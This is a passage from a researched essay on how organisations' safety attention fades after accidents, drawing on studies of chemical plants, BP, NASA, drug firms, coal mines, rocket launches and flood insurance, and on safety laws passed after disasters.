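Many companies measure safety attention by surveying their staff. Psychologists use the term safety climate for employees' shared impression of how much priority safety has at their site. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, tested how long such a survey continues to predict incidents.

The researchers worked with a multinational chemical manufacturer that surveyed its staff during one month of 2007, and had usable answers from 7,467 employees at 42 sites in 12 countries. The employees rated eight statements, for example that their supervisor insists on protective equipment even when it is uncomfortable. The researchers then compared each site's average score with the company's log of more than 14,000 incidents from the two years before the survey and the two years after it. The log included fires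 and chemical releases as well as injuries. The company graded these incidents by severity. Level 1 meant first-aid injuries or damage under $10,000, and Level 2 meant injuries such as broken bones, or damage of $10,000 to $150,000. Deaths and disabling accidents were too rare to analyse.

Bergman and colleagues counted incidents over the first month after the survey, the first two months, and so on up to 24 months. For each period they calculated how much of the difference between sites the survey score explained, after allowing for region, the danger of each site's processes and a few other factors. For the more serious Level 2 incidents, the score explained 10.8% of the difference over the first month, 5.3% over the first three months, 1.9% over four months and about 1% or less over longer periods. The survey was therefore useful for predicting these incidents for about three months. For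 Level 1 incidents, the score explained 3 to 6% of the difference over every period from two months to two years. It explained none of the difference in near misses.

Three months is how long a survey score stayed useful, not the half-life of safety attention. The score may have become outdated because attention changed at the sites, or a handful of accidents may have shifted the results. The four-month total includes the three-month total, so the drop from 5.3% to 1.9% came from adding one month of incidents. With only 42 sites, the team did not rely on tests of statistical significance. Even so, a company that surveys its staff once a year is probably using an outdated figure for most of the year, and Bergman and colleagues recommend surveys every quarter or even every month.

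They also tested whether past incidents predicted the scores. Level 2 incidents in the month before the survey explained 5.8% of the difference in scores between sites. Incidents over the seven to twelve months before explained almost nothing, but those over 23 months explained 8%. Forgetting doesn't easily explain this U-shape, and chance could have produced it. Sites with more recent incidents had lower scores, so staff may have taken an accident as a sign that their site cared less about safety than they had thought. A low score after an accident is therefore compatible with a rise in safety attention.

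The company's log also contains a good example of a change in reporting. In the year before the survey, the average site reported about 5 near misses a month on the study's per-employee scale. The average rose to about 17 in months two to six after the survey, then fell to 6 in month seven. Incidents that caused damage rose by only about a quarter over the same five months. A few sites probably accounted for most of the surge, because the variation between sites was far larger than the average. The most likely explanation is that the survey, or a campaign that came with it, led people to report events they would normally have ignored. Someone using near-miss reports to measure danger would have concluded that the plants became three times as dangerous and then recovered within half a year.

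### Plants that repeat their own accidents

*Lessons from Disaster* (1993), by Trevor Kletz, a former safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, describes accidents that happened again in the same company, often after ten years or so, when the people who remembered the first one had left. In one example, ICI learned in the 1920s that before workers open up equipment, they should block the pipe with a metal plate as well as close the valve. By the late 1960s the practice had lapsed at one of its plants, and three men died when hot oil escaped from a pump under repair.

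Kletz's cases show that a company can completely forget the lesson of an accident and have the same accident again. They cannot be used to estimate how quickly companies forget, because he chose accidents that had recurred, and plants where a forty-year-old rule still works go unreported.

The oil company BP had two disasters five years apart. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken its falling rate of everyday injuries for evidence of good process safety. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed a fine of $87 million, largely because BP had not fixed hazards at the refinery as it had agreed. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people.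 Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work.

Other explanations fit the two accidents at least as well as the idea that BP forgot its lesson within five years. The refinery and the well belonged to different divisions, and another company ran the rig, so the drilling side may never have learned the lesson. The proposed fine did concern the refinery, but it suggests that BP never finished the repairs, not that it finished them and let them lapse. The distinction matters for making lessons last, because continued vigilance at the refinery would not have protected the rig.

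*On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, from UT Austin News, lists BP with NASA as an organisation that repeats its mistakes. However, the study's theory is based on NASA, and its data come from drug companies.

### Drug companies after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, used the Challenger and Columbia accidents to explain why an organisation might improve and then lose that improvement. In their theory, a serious error makes an organisation focus more on safety and less on competing aims, such as efficiency or innovation. As time passes without another error, the focus on safety fades, the competing aims regain attention, and the activity they bring leads to the next error. At NASA, the main competing aim after Challenger was saving money, and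 the cycle from Challenger to Columbia took 17 years.

The theory was drawn from two accidents at one agency and was bound to fit them, so the three researchers tested it on other organisations. They studied all 146 companies that introduced a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, between 1997 and 2004. In that time, 48 of them had a serious error. An error counted as serious if the company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the FDA refused to approve a new drug, or a drug had to carry a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label. The researchers measured safety focus by drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials, and innovation focus by the number of patent applications.

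After a serious error, drug companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested more and published more articles about trials. The extra caution declined over time. Polidoro told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at innovation and safety at once.

Some of this pattern would appear even if vigilance never changed. When the FDA refuses a drug, running another trial is the normal way to get it approved, and after a boxed warning the regulator may ask for further studies. In both cases testing rises to meet a requirement and falls once it is met, much as flood insurance coverage in New York fell when a three-year obligation ended. Patent applications may drop because a company that has lost a profitable drug has less money for research. Articles appear years after a trial begins, so a year's count partly reflects earlier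 decisions. The data also cover only eight years, so a company that had its error in 2002 could be followed only briefly. The study is good evidence that drug companies change direction after a serious error, but weaker evidence that they later forget it.

### Drug plants between inspections

Inspections can also restore attention, and they happen often enough to study. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used FDA inspection records to track how well drug factories around the world kept to the routines that maintain product quality. Adherence tended to decay over time, and FDA inspections halted the decay only temporarily. The Illinois News Bureau's report on the study described the drift as pervasive even in strictly regulated industries.

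Their statistical model uses the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, so each doubling of the gap adds the same amount of decay. A plant would slip as much between the sixth month and the twelfth as in the whole of the second year, and as much again over the third and fourth years together. The decay is therefore fastest just after the inspectors leave, which resembles how online attention fades. The researchers chose the logarithm, though, and another curve might fit about as well. The *Erratum* (2020) reverses the sign of one of their estimates, from −0.037 to 0.037, on a term that combines this logarithm with a second variable.

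The FDA does not choose which plants to inspect at random. If it returns sooner to plants it distrusts, the plants with short gaps between inspections will include many poor ones, and the decay will look slower than it is. Inspectors' findings also measure accident risk only indirectly, since a plant can neglect its paperwork for years without harming a patient.

Plants varied significantly in how fast they decayed, and nobody has fully explained why. In a commentary in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), the economist Richard Manning notes that firms with several factories decayed less than firms with one. He adds that the data do not allow comparisons beyond the US and Europe, and that the study could not show how plants can avoid such lapses.

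### Coal mines after a death

Coal mining offers a more direct measure of safety. Deaths are much harder to leave out of accident records than cuts and near misses. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) used the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's records to study whether American mines learn from disaster. According to BYU, where Madsen worked, the data covered 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines between 1983 and 2006.

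After a fatal accident, another at the same mine was about 85% less likely over the next two years. The risk then began to rise and was back to normal about five years after the accident. A minor accident made a fatal one 7% less likely, but only for the following year. Madsen told BYU that he had expected people to remember for a little longer.

The half-life formula does not describe this curve well, because the protection holds steady for two years before it starts to fall. If 10% is the smallest effect detectable in the data, the fall from 85% to 10% takes about three halvings. Over the three years from the second to the fifth, that gives a half-life of about one year, starting in year three.

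The 85% reduction is based on rather few events. By Madsen's figures, an average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. At that rate, the mines that had the 938 accidents would have had about eight more in the next two years, and an 85% reduction would leave one. Mines where somebody has died are probably larger and more dangerous than average, so the expected number was higher, but it may still have been small. A mine that closes for months or cuts its working hours after a death also has fewer accidents, even if it has learned nothing.

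*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) analysed the same agency's records for underground mines from 2000 to 2014 and found much less change at the mine where the death happened. Federal inspections there rose by 31% in the first year and remained elevated in the second. The rate of less severe accidents was 14% lower in the second year, but the rates of death and severe injury did not change significantly.

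The two studies disagree partly because they cover different mines. Gowrisankaran and colleagues report 0.3 deaths per million hours worked and an average of 45,100 hours per mine per quarter, or about one death per mine every 18 years. Madsen's figure of one every 250 years implies that most of his mines were small or much less dangerous. The later study also compares each mine with its own average, so a mine that is always dangerous does not distort the result. But deaths are so rare in both studies that a large effect could go undetected. "No significant change" is therefore weak evidence that mines learned nothing.

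### Mines near a disaster

The more surprising result is about mines that had no accident of their own. Gowrisankaran and colleagues define a disaster as an accident that kills at least five people. Five disasters in American coal mines killed a total of 68 people during the period they studied. They excluded those five mines, because physical damage could have changed both output and safety there, and studied the other mines in the same state as each disaster.

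In the second year after a disaster, less severe accidents at those other mines were 18% lower and deaths were 80% lower. The mines also produced 11% less coal per hour worked. The state's coal industry gained about 280 managers, an increase of more than 40%. Federal inspectors came no more often, so the mines seem to have changed without extra enforcement. Results were similar for mines within 200 kilometres of the disaster and weaker for those within 400 kilometres.

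The change also came slowly, with less severe accidents falling from the third quarter after the disaster and productivity from the fifth. Fear alone should have had its largest effect in the first weeks, so the delay suggests that the mines also took steps that take longer, such as hiring managers and changing how people work. Even so, accident rates showed no effect beyond two years. The loss of productivity seemed to persist, although the evidence for that is marginal.

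Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued the safety gains at $1.93 per hour worked and the lost output at $4.84, about two and a half times as much. They assumed that avoiding a death is worth $6.5 million. Most of the $1.93 comes from the 80% fall in deaths, their least reliable estimate. It fails the placebo test because deaths in the same state were already significantly lower than usual in three of the eight quarters before a disaster. They accept that the true effect is probably smaller.

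The sample has 24,035 quarterly records, but all of the variation that matters comes from five disasters in four states. Two of the five happened in 2006 in the neighbouring states of West Virginia and Kentucky. If something else changed in those states that year, the method could not easily separate its effect from that of the disasters.

It is even less clear whether an accident makes mines safer across the whole country. Madsen found that one fatal accident lowered the likelihood of another at any American mine by 2.5 to 3%. The effect grew stronger after three or four years, probably because of new regulation, and then faded. But *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* (2014) reports no significant effect of a disaster on mines nationwide. Madsen's figure is also hard to accept as it stands. His data contain about 39 fatal accidents a year. If each one cut the risk everywhere by 2.5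 to 3%, and the cuts multiplied, one year's accidents would reduce the national risk by more than 60%. Either the effects overlap a great deal or the estimate is too high.

### Successful flights and failed ones

Shuttle flights had seal damage before the Challenger accident and foam strikes before the Columbia accident, and managers came to see each safe landing as evidence that the damage was tolerable. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing, but NASA's managers did not obtain them.

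The Shuttle's redesigned booster joint caused no further accident in the program's remaining 25 years. But NASA went back to treating a safe landing as proof of safety, this time with a different part. An investigation that checked only whether the seals were still sound would have found nothing wrong.

In 2002, the year before the Columbia accident, a piece of insulation broke off the Shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission continued and NASA did little to follow it up. After Columbia, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), management researcher Vinit Desai says the responses differed because people considered the Atlantis flight a success and the Columbia flight a failure.

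Desai and Madsen examined whether rocket operators in general behave this way. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed more than 4,600 orbital launches by operators in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They modelled how past successes and failures affected the chance of the next launch failing, allowing for old experience to lose value at a steady rate. After one year, operators kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

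Keeping 89% a year gives a half-life of about six years, and keeping 34% gives about eight months. If the first rate applied to NASA, about 14% of what it learned from Challenger would have remained when Columbia flew 17 years later.

Madsen and Desai reported little significant learning from success, so their 34% figure for how much of that learning fades is doubtful. The figure for failures faces a more serious objection, which concerns the method.

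*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a standard way of studying such data finds learning where there is none. The method predicts each outcome from the number of past successes and the number of past failures. Suppose a rocket operator never learns, and every launch has the same 1% chance of failing. If its launches are grouped by how many failures came before them, each complete group is a run of successes that ends in one failure. Within a group, the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest, so past successes appear to make failure more likely. The estimated effect of past failures has to offset this, so past failures appear to make the next launch safer.

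The method correctly found no effect in less than 1% of 1,000 simulated histories of this kind. The same problem appeared in real records of American liver transplants. The method suggested that hospitals learned from patients who died within a day, but it showed about twice as much learning when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones. A simpler test of whether such a death changed the odds of another at the same hospital's next transplant found a slightly higher risk and no sign of learning.

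The paper lists Madsen and Desai's launch study among those that used the method, though it notes that individual studies vary it in ways that may reduce the error. Madsen and Desai let old experience lose value, which probably helps a little. But if only 11% of the failure count disappears each year, the count is still close to a running total. The error also pushes results towards their finding that failures improve performance and successes do not. Their six-year half-life is the only published one for rocket launches, or nearly the only one, but another method should confirm it before anyone plans around it.

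### Why the estimates disagree

The studies disagree about how fast safety attention fades mostly because they measured different things. A survey score describes one moment at each site, so it goes out of date within months. Testing and inspection results show what people did, and they change with what a regulator demands. Accident rates depend on many things, including new equipment, which may protect workers for decades. Several of these estimates could therefore be true of the same company.

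The 85% and 80% reductions in mine deaths are the kind of result that usually shrinks when somebody repeats the study with more data. When accidents are rare, a modest improvement is hard to tell from luck, so the estimates that are statistically significant tend to be the ones that chance has inflated. Journals also prefer to publish statistically significant results.

Changes in reporting affect less severe accidents most. Gowrisankaran and colleagues acknowledge that US government data may undercount nonfatal injuries. After a disaster, frightened supervisors might record more minor injuries, which would hide a real improvement in safety, or record fewer to avoid trouble, which would make safety seem to improve when it hadn't. Severe accidents are harder to hide, and they showed no consistent change, so part of the 18% fall in less severe accidents at nearby mines may be a fall in reporting.

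None of these studies measured how much companies spent on process safety after an accident. Spending data would be useful because budgets were the first thing NASA cut. The mine studies that estimate when an accident's effect ended put the end one to five years after the accident, somewhat sooner than most of the insurance estimates.

| Who | What they measured | Size of the effect | How long it lasted |
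|---|---|---|---|
| Bergman and colleagues | Power of a safety survey to predict more serious incidents | Explained 10.8% of the difference between sites in month one | About 3 months |
| Bergman and colleagues | Power of the same survey to predict minor incidents | Explained 3 to 6% | At least 2 years |
| Haunschild and colleagues | Drug testing and patents after a serious error | Testing up, patents down | Weakened over time |
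| Anand and colleagues | Drug plants' adherence to quality routines | Inspection halted the decay | Decay resumed, fastest at first |
| Madsen | Fatal accidents at a mine after a fatal accident there | −85% | Full for 2 years, gone by 5 |
| Madsen | Fatal accidents at a mine after a minor accident there | −7% | 1 year |
| Madsen | Fatal accidents at any US mine after a fatal accident | −2.5 to −3% | Stronger after 3 to 4 years, then tapered off |
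| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Less severe accidents at a mine after a death there | −14% in year two | Not tracked beyond 2 years |
| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Less severe accidents at other mines in a state after a disaster | −18% in year two | No lasting effect beyond 2 years |
| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Deaths at those mines | −80% in year two, probably too high | No lasting effect beyond 2 years |
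| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Coal per hour worked at those mines | −11% in year two | Possibly permanent |
| *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* | Activity at mines nationwide after a disaster | None detected | – |
| Madsen and Desai, in strategy+business | Knowledge from failed launches | 11% lost each year | Half-life of about 6 years |
| Madsen and Desai, in strategy+business | Knowledge from successful launches | 66% lost each year | Half-life of about 8 months |

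## Finding out why attention is fading

To choose a remedy, a company needs to know why its safety attention is fading, as well as how fast. Refresher courses, for example, won't help staff who know the rules but have no time to follow them. At least five causes can produce the same decline, and several often act at once. They leave different traces, mostly in records that the company already keeps.

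### Recent years count for more

Gallagher explains the fall in flood insurance take-up with a model of how people learn. A household starts with a rough belief about the yearly chance of a flood and revises it each year. If it treats all years equally, its estimate is

(S + α) / (t + α + β)

where t is the number of years observed and S is the number of floods in them. The constants α and β describe the starting belief, as if the household had already seen α floods in α + β years. The longer the record, the less a new flood changes the estimate.

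Gallagher's alternative adds one number, δ. A year k years back counts as δ^k of a year, and a flood in that year counts as δ^k of a flood. If δ is 1, every past year counts in full. If δ is 0.8, a flood three years ago counts as about half a flood.

The table shows how many percentage points a new flood adds to a household's estimate of the yearly risk. The household starts with a belief of 10% (α = 1, β = 9) and has 50 years of records before the flood.

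| Years since the flood | All years count equally | Each year back counts 20% less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

With δ at 0.8, the weighted record never exceeds five years' worth, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. One flood therefore moves the estimate four times as far, and the effect then shrinks by 20% a year, a half-life of 3.1 years. In general, the half-life is ln 2 divided by −ln δ. If purchases move in proportion to beliefs, the half-life of two and a half to four years that fits Gallagher's towns would mean a δ of about 0.76 to 0.84.

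Gallagher simulated beliefs for each county from its flood declarations since 1958 and compared them with actual insurance purchases. The version that weighted all past years equally generally predicted too small a jump in purchases after a flood and too slow a fall afterwards. Wherever a version fitted acceptably, the best-fitting δ was below 1, meaning that older years counted for less, although he had allowed values up to 1.05.

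A company can check for this cause by asking people who were there for the incident how likely a repeat is, and asking them again every year. If their estimates fall while the equipment and the work stay the same, they are discounting the past. The remedy is to show people the long-term record when they make decisions, and to make multi-year commitments while their estimates are still high. Gallagher suggests flood insurance policies that run for several years or renew automatically. He also warns that some households may overreact at first, and such a policy would then lock in too much cover.

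### Quiet years pass for proof

People can remember an accident well and still relax, because they treat each uneventful year as evidence that the danger has gone. Quiet years are some evidence of this, but people usually infer far more from them than they should. In the example above, the household that counts all years equally would lower its estimate only from 11.5% to 9.9% over ten quiet years.

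Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA reviewers often accepted a known risk because earlier flights had survived it, and that their criteria slowly became less strict. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a booster seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had not failed until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seal to erode at all. Feynman compared it to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, which has no safety factor even if it still stands.

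He found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. By 1986, NASA was certifying one set of turbine blades for 1,375 seconds, even though blades had already cracked within that time, and some argued that a blade should count as failed only if it broke right through.

The Shuttle's 87 safe flights between its two accidents were weak evidence of safety. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for judging such records. If something has not happened in n attempts, the risk per attempt could still be as high as 3/n, at the 95% confidence limit. The rule works for n above 30, and for the Shuttle it allows a risk of up to about 3.4% per flight, or one in 29. For shorter records the exact formula is 1 −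 0.05^(1/n), so ten years without an accident are compatible with a risk as high as 26% a year.

Near misses often add to this false comfort instead of correcting it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur went on to underestimate the danger and take more risks. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, safety professionals are nearly alone in seeing a near miss as a warning before anything bad has happened.

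Attention may be fading because people treat luck as evidence of safety, and written approvals are the best place to check for this. People are making this mistake if their only reason for accepting an anomaly is that nothing went wrong last time, or if somebody raised a limit after a reading came close to it. More reminders of the old accident will do little to fix this. Reviewers need a rule that past success alone cannot justify a waiver, and that each near-miss report must state what stopped the event from becoming an accident.

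### The people who remember are outnumbered

Suppose a company has 500 employees when an incident happens. Headcount then doubles each year, and 15% of employees leave each year. After two years the company employs 2,000 people. Of the original 500, 0.85 × 0.85 × 500 ≈ 361 remain, so about 18% of staff were there for the incident.

The share is 43% after one year and 8% after three, a half-life of about ten months. Most of the decline comes from growth. The half-life would be 4.3 years with the same departures and no growth. It would be one year with the same growth and no departures, so a fast-growing company can lose its memory of an accident quickly even if its staff stay.

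The loss is also uneven. If the company forms teams of five at random, 37% of them will have nobody from the time of the incident after two years, and about two thirds will have nobody after three. (If recent hires leave sooner than veterans, the figures are a little better than this.)

Turnover can make attention jump and then fall even if nobody forgets anything. In a second version of his simulation, Gallagher assumed that homeowners knew only about floods from their own years in the county, and that 5.5% of residents moved each year, the average for 1980 to 2007. Many versions of this model fitted the insurance data acceptably when homeowners gave equal weight to every year they knew about. Newcomers have few years to go on, so a single flood or a single quiet year changes their estimate of the risk a lot.

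Gallagher could not separate forgetting from turnover because his data did not distinguish new policyholders from people who had renewed. Companies have the equivalent information because they know when everyone joined. If long-serving staff still do a check and newer staff skip it, the cause is turnover, and the company needs to teach newcomers why the check exists. If both groups now skip it equally often, training newcomers will not bring it back.

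### Production pressure

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the best-known account of how ordinary work becomes dangerous. It describes work as movement inside a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company fails financially, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move work towards the safety edge. People constantly vary how they work and keep the variations that save money or effort, so work can drift towards that edge without anyone deciding it should or meaning harm.

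They also can't see how close they are to an accident. A hazardous plant has several defences, and if someone breaches one, nothing visible happens because the others hold. One department's safety margin therefore depends on what other departments have already done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people had added heavy equipment to the ship, let trucks carry excess loads, taken too many passengers and kept the crew short of time. Each was trying to do their own job cheaply, and none could see the combined effect.

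On this account, the rise in safety attention after an accident counters the drift towards unsafe work only while somebody sustains it. Rasmussen thought wider safety margins would not solve the problem, because people adapt and use them up. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

Rasmussen's evidence came from accident investigations, including those of Bhopal and Chernobyl. These would leave out companies that faced the same pressure and did not drift, so they cannot show how common drift is. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, which shows that his account is coherent but not that real companies drift this way.

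*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) provides field evidence of production pressure from more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, oil and cars. The studies cover efforts to improve production, not accident prevention, but both take staff time away from production. If a manager skips maintenance or training, output rises at once because staff have more hours for production. The equipment deteriorates only later. Repairs then take up the hours that would have gone into maintenance, so the equipment deteriorates further.

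Managers can easily learn the wrong lesson from this. In Repenning and Sterman's illustration, a manager presses each worker for six more productive hours a week. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, three times the real gain, and concludes that the staff had been slacking. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue projects in trouble. The study's title, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened," quotes a car engineer on the people who prevent the trouble.

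At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, one team had known for eight years how to fix a problem that was wasting butane, but believed they had no time to do it. When they did, the fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

Production pressure can be recognised when staff can explain the lesson correctly but don't act on it, and when the hours they spend on safety fall in busy weeks and don't recover in quiet ones. The remedy is to give safety work time and money that production managers cannot take back, and to keep providing them through a period when doing so looks like a mistake. Lima's maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of its improvement programme, before the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. A programme is also at risk after it succeeds. At the chemical company Du Pont, a similar programme cut maintenance costs by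 a fifth at the plants that adopted it, but company-wide job cuts then weakened it.

### What a slow response costs

Pressure to keep producing can also delay the response to an accident, and a delay affects how much the company has learned when the next one comes. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned the theory behind the drug-company study into a simulation in 2024. A serious error raises attention, which then erodes. Safety knowledge follows attention with a lag:

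change in knowledge per month = (attention − knowledge) / T

T is the time the company takes to learn when attention is above knowledge, or to forget when attention is below it. The next error becomes more likely as the company's knowledge falls. In one run, the company alternates between learning and forgetting in smaller and smaller swings, and ends with slightly more knowledge than it started with.

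Liu and Triantis conclude that a delayed response changes how well a company learns in later cycles. They don't vary the delay in any of the runs they show, but a simplified version of their equation shows why it would matter. Suppose that attention starts at 100 after an accident and halves every 12 months, that knowledge starts at zero, and that T is 24 months for forgetting.

| Company's response | Highest level of knowledge | Knowledge left after 3 years |
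|---|---|---|
| Starts at once, T = 3 months for learning | 69 | 40 |
| Starts at once, T = 12 months for learning | 44 | 31 |
| Waits a year, then T = 3 months for learning | 35 | 27 |

The company that waits a year, perhaps for a final investigation report, learns just as quickly once it begins, but by then half the attention has gone. If its next accident comes after three years, it will have a third less knowledge than the company that started at once. In the model, that accident is also more likely to happen. The numbers are invented and nobody has tested the model against real data, so they only illustrate the mechanism. In practice, a company should check how long it took to change anything after the incident. If it took many months, the company needs interim measures in the first weeks, which it can revise when the investigation is complete.

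In two of the published runs, a profit-focused firm builds up more safety knowledge than a safety-focused one, because it has more errors to learn from. A long list of lessons learned is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe.

### The press and politicians move on

Some safety attention exists because outsiders are asking about safety. Gallagher's television data give some idea of how much that outside interest depends on news coverage. Between 2003 and 2007, local stations in markets with a declared flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. The ratio was 4.3 where the flood hit a larger share of the market's population and 2.3 where it hit a smaller share. Insurance take-up in towns that hadn't flooded also rose more when more of the market had flooded. Stations seem to have run fewer stories about a flood when it came in the same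 month as major national news, although that news had no bearing on the danger.

Questions from reporters, legislators and the board give managers a reason to keep safety on the agenda. An investigator can check whether they are the main reason by comparing the dates of those questions with the dates on which senior managers discussed safety. If the discussions stopped soon after the questions did, outside attention was driving them. The investigator can also compare two similarly serious hazards, only one of which made the news. A company that spent heavily on the publicised hazard and ignored the other was responding to publicity.

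The remedy is a duty to report or an inspection with a fixed date, so that an outsider keeps asking about safety, which internal training cannot replace. The time to arrange this is the policy window, the short period after an event when lawmakers are willing to act.

### When fading is right

Fading attention can be a reasonable correction, because the first reaction may have been too strong. Firms near hurricanes hoarded cash they did not need, and mines' precautions after nearby disasters probably cost more than they were worth. Dropping flood insurance can also be reasonable, since most premiums were 30 to 40% above the damage the programme expected to pay for.

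In the model of belief, a justified decline can turn into an unjustified one. Suppose the earlier household, with δ at 0.8, has a flood exactly every ten years, so that the true chance is 10%. The household's estimate is 14.1% in the year of a flood, falls below 10% in the fourth year afterwards, and is 7.7% just before the next flood. The fading corrects an overreaction for the first three years after the flood and is a mistake after that, but the shape of the curve doesn't show when the change happens.

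Attention may also be fading because the hazard has changed. Discounting old floods is an error only if the chance of a flood stays constant, which Gallagher assumed and found no evidence against. Companies replace equipment and change products, so an accident from twenty years ago may have less to teach them. Attention can also fade too slowly. Wachter and Zhu (2024), in *Learning with Rare Disasters*, show that if a danger varies over time and nobody can observe it directly, a perfectly rational person can keep believing it is high for years after it has fallen.

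Attention may also fade because somebody has fixed the problem. Gallagher considered whether households stopped buying flood insurance because their towns had built flood defences. He rejected the idea, partly because most large flood-control works date from before 1980 and partly because insurance purchases rose and fell in the same way after each new flood in the same town. If the defences had worked, households should have reacted less the next time.

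Four questions help to tell a solved problem from a forgotten one:

1. **What changed, and does it work when nobody is thinking about it?** A redesigned part does. A promise to be careful does not.
2. **Has anyone tested the change under the conditions of the original incident?** Feynman listed the engine problems that engineers had probably solved separately from the rest, but he still allowed for fixes that had missed the true cause. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, and only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds, or about one in 500 for each engine on each flight.
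3. **Do the warning events still happen at the old rate?** If they do, the hazard is still there. If reports of them have fallen, check an automatic record, because people may simply have stopped reporting.
4. **Who decided to reduce the attention, when, and on what evidence?** When a company has solved a problem, somebody can usually point to the decision. When it has forgotten one, the meetings just became rarer.

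By this test, NASA was right to worry less about the Shuttle's booster joint after redesigning it, but wrong to worry less about the foam, which kept striking the Shuttle.

If the problem is still there but the first reaction looks excessive, the company should compare the cost of the precaution with the harm it prevents. Suppose an extra inspection costs $200,000 a year and an accident would cost $50 million. If the inspection lowers the yearly chance of an accident by half a percentage point, it prevents an expected $250,000 of harm a year and should stay. If it lowers the chance by a fifth of a point, it prevents an expected $100,000, and dropping it is sensible even if the accident is still on everyone's mind.

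## Writing lessons into law, inspection and independent investigation

A law can keep a precaution in place after people have stopped worrying about the danger, if lawmakers pass it while they are still worried. The time between an accident and the resulting law roughly indicates how long the policy window stays open. The last column of the table gives the time until the law's main duty applied, which was often long after the law passed.

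| Accident | Law or rule | Accident to law | Accident to main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatsworth rail collision, California, September 2008 | Rail Safety Improvement Act | 34 days | 12 years (automatic braking) |
| Sago coal mine explosion, West Virginia, January 2006 | MINER Act | 5 months | 3 years 5 months (underground communications) |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, USSR, April 1986 | Two international conventions | 5 months | 6 months (duty to notify other countries) |
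| Exxon Valdez oil spill, Alaska, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | 26 years (last single-hulled tankers) |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, December 1984 | US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | 22 months | 3 years 10 months (local emergency plans) |
| West fertiliser explosion, Texas, April 2013 | Changes to the Risk Management Program | 3 years 9 months | Not yet |
| Piper Alpha platform fire, North Sea, July 1988 | UK safety case regulations | 4 years 11 months | 7 years 5 months (every platform) |
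| Seveso dioxin release, Italy, July 1976 | European directive | 5 years 11 months | 7 years 6 months |
| Bhopal gas leak | US Clean Air Act Amendments | 5 years 11 months | 14 years 6 months (Risk Management Program) |

Five of the nine laws came within two years of the accident. A later accident or a long inquiry usually helped the slower ones pass. The Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990, for example, came nearly six years after Bhopal but only 13 months after an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. Two years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long one accident can keep lawmakers interested. But a law passed after 17 months shows only that interest lasted at least that long, and the table leaves out the many accidents that led to no law.

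### What the quick cases had ready

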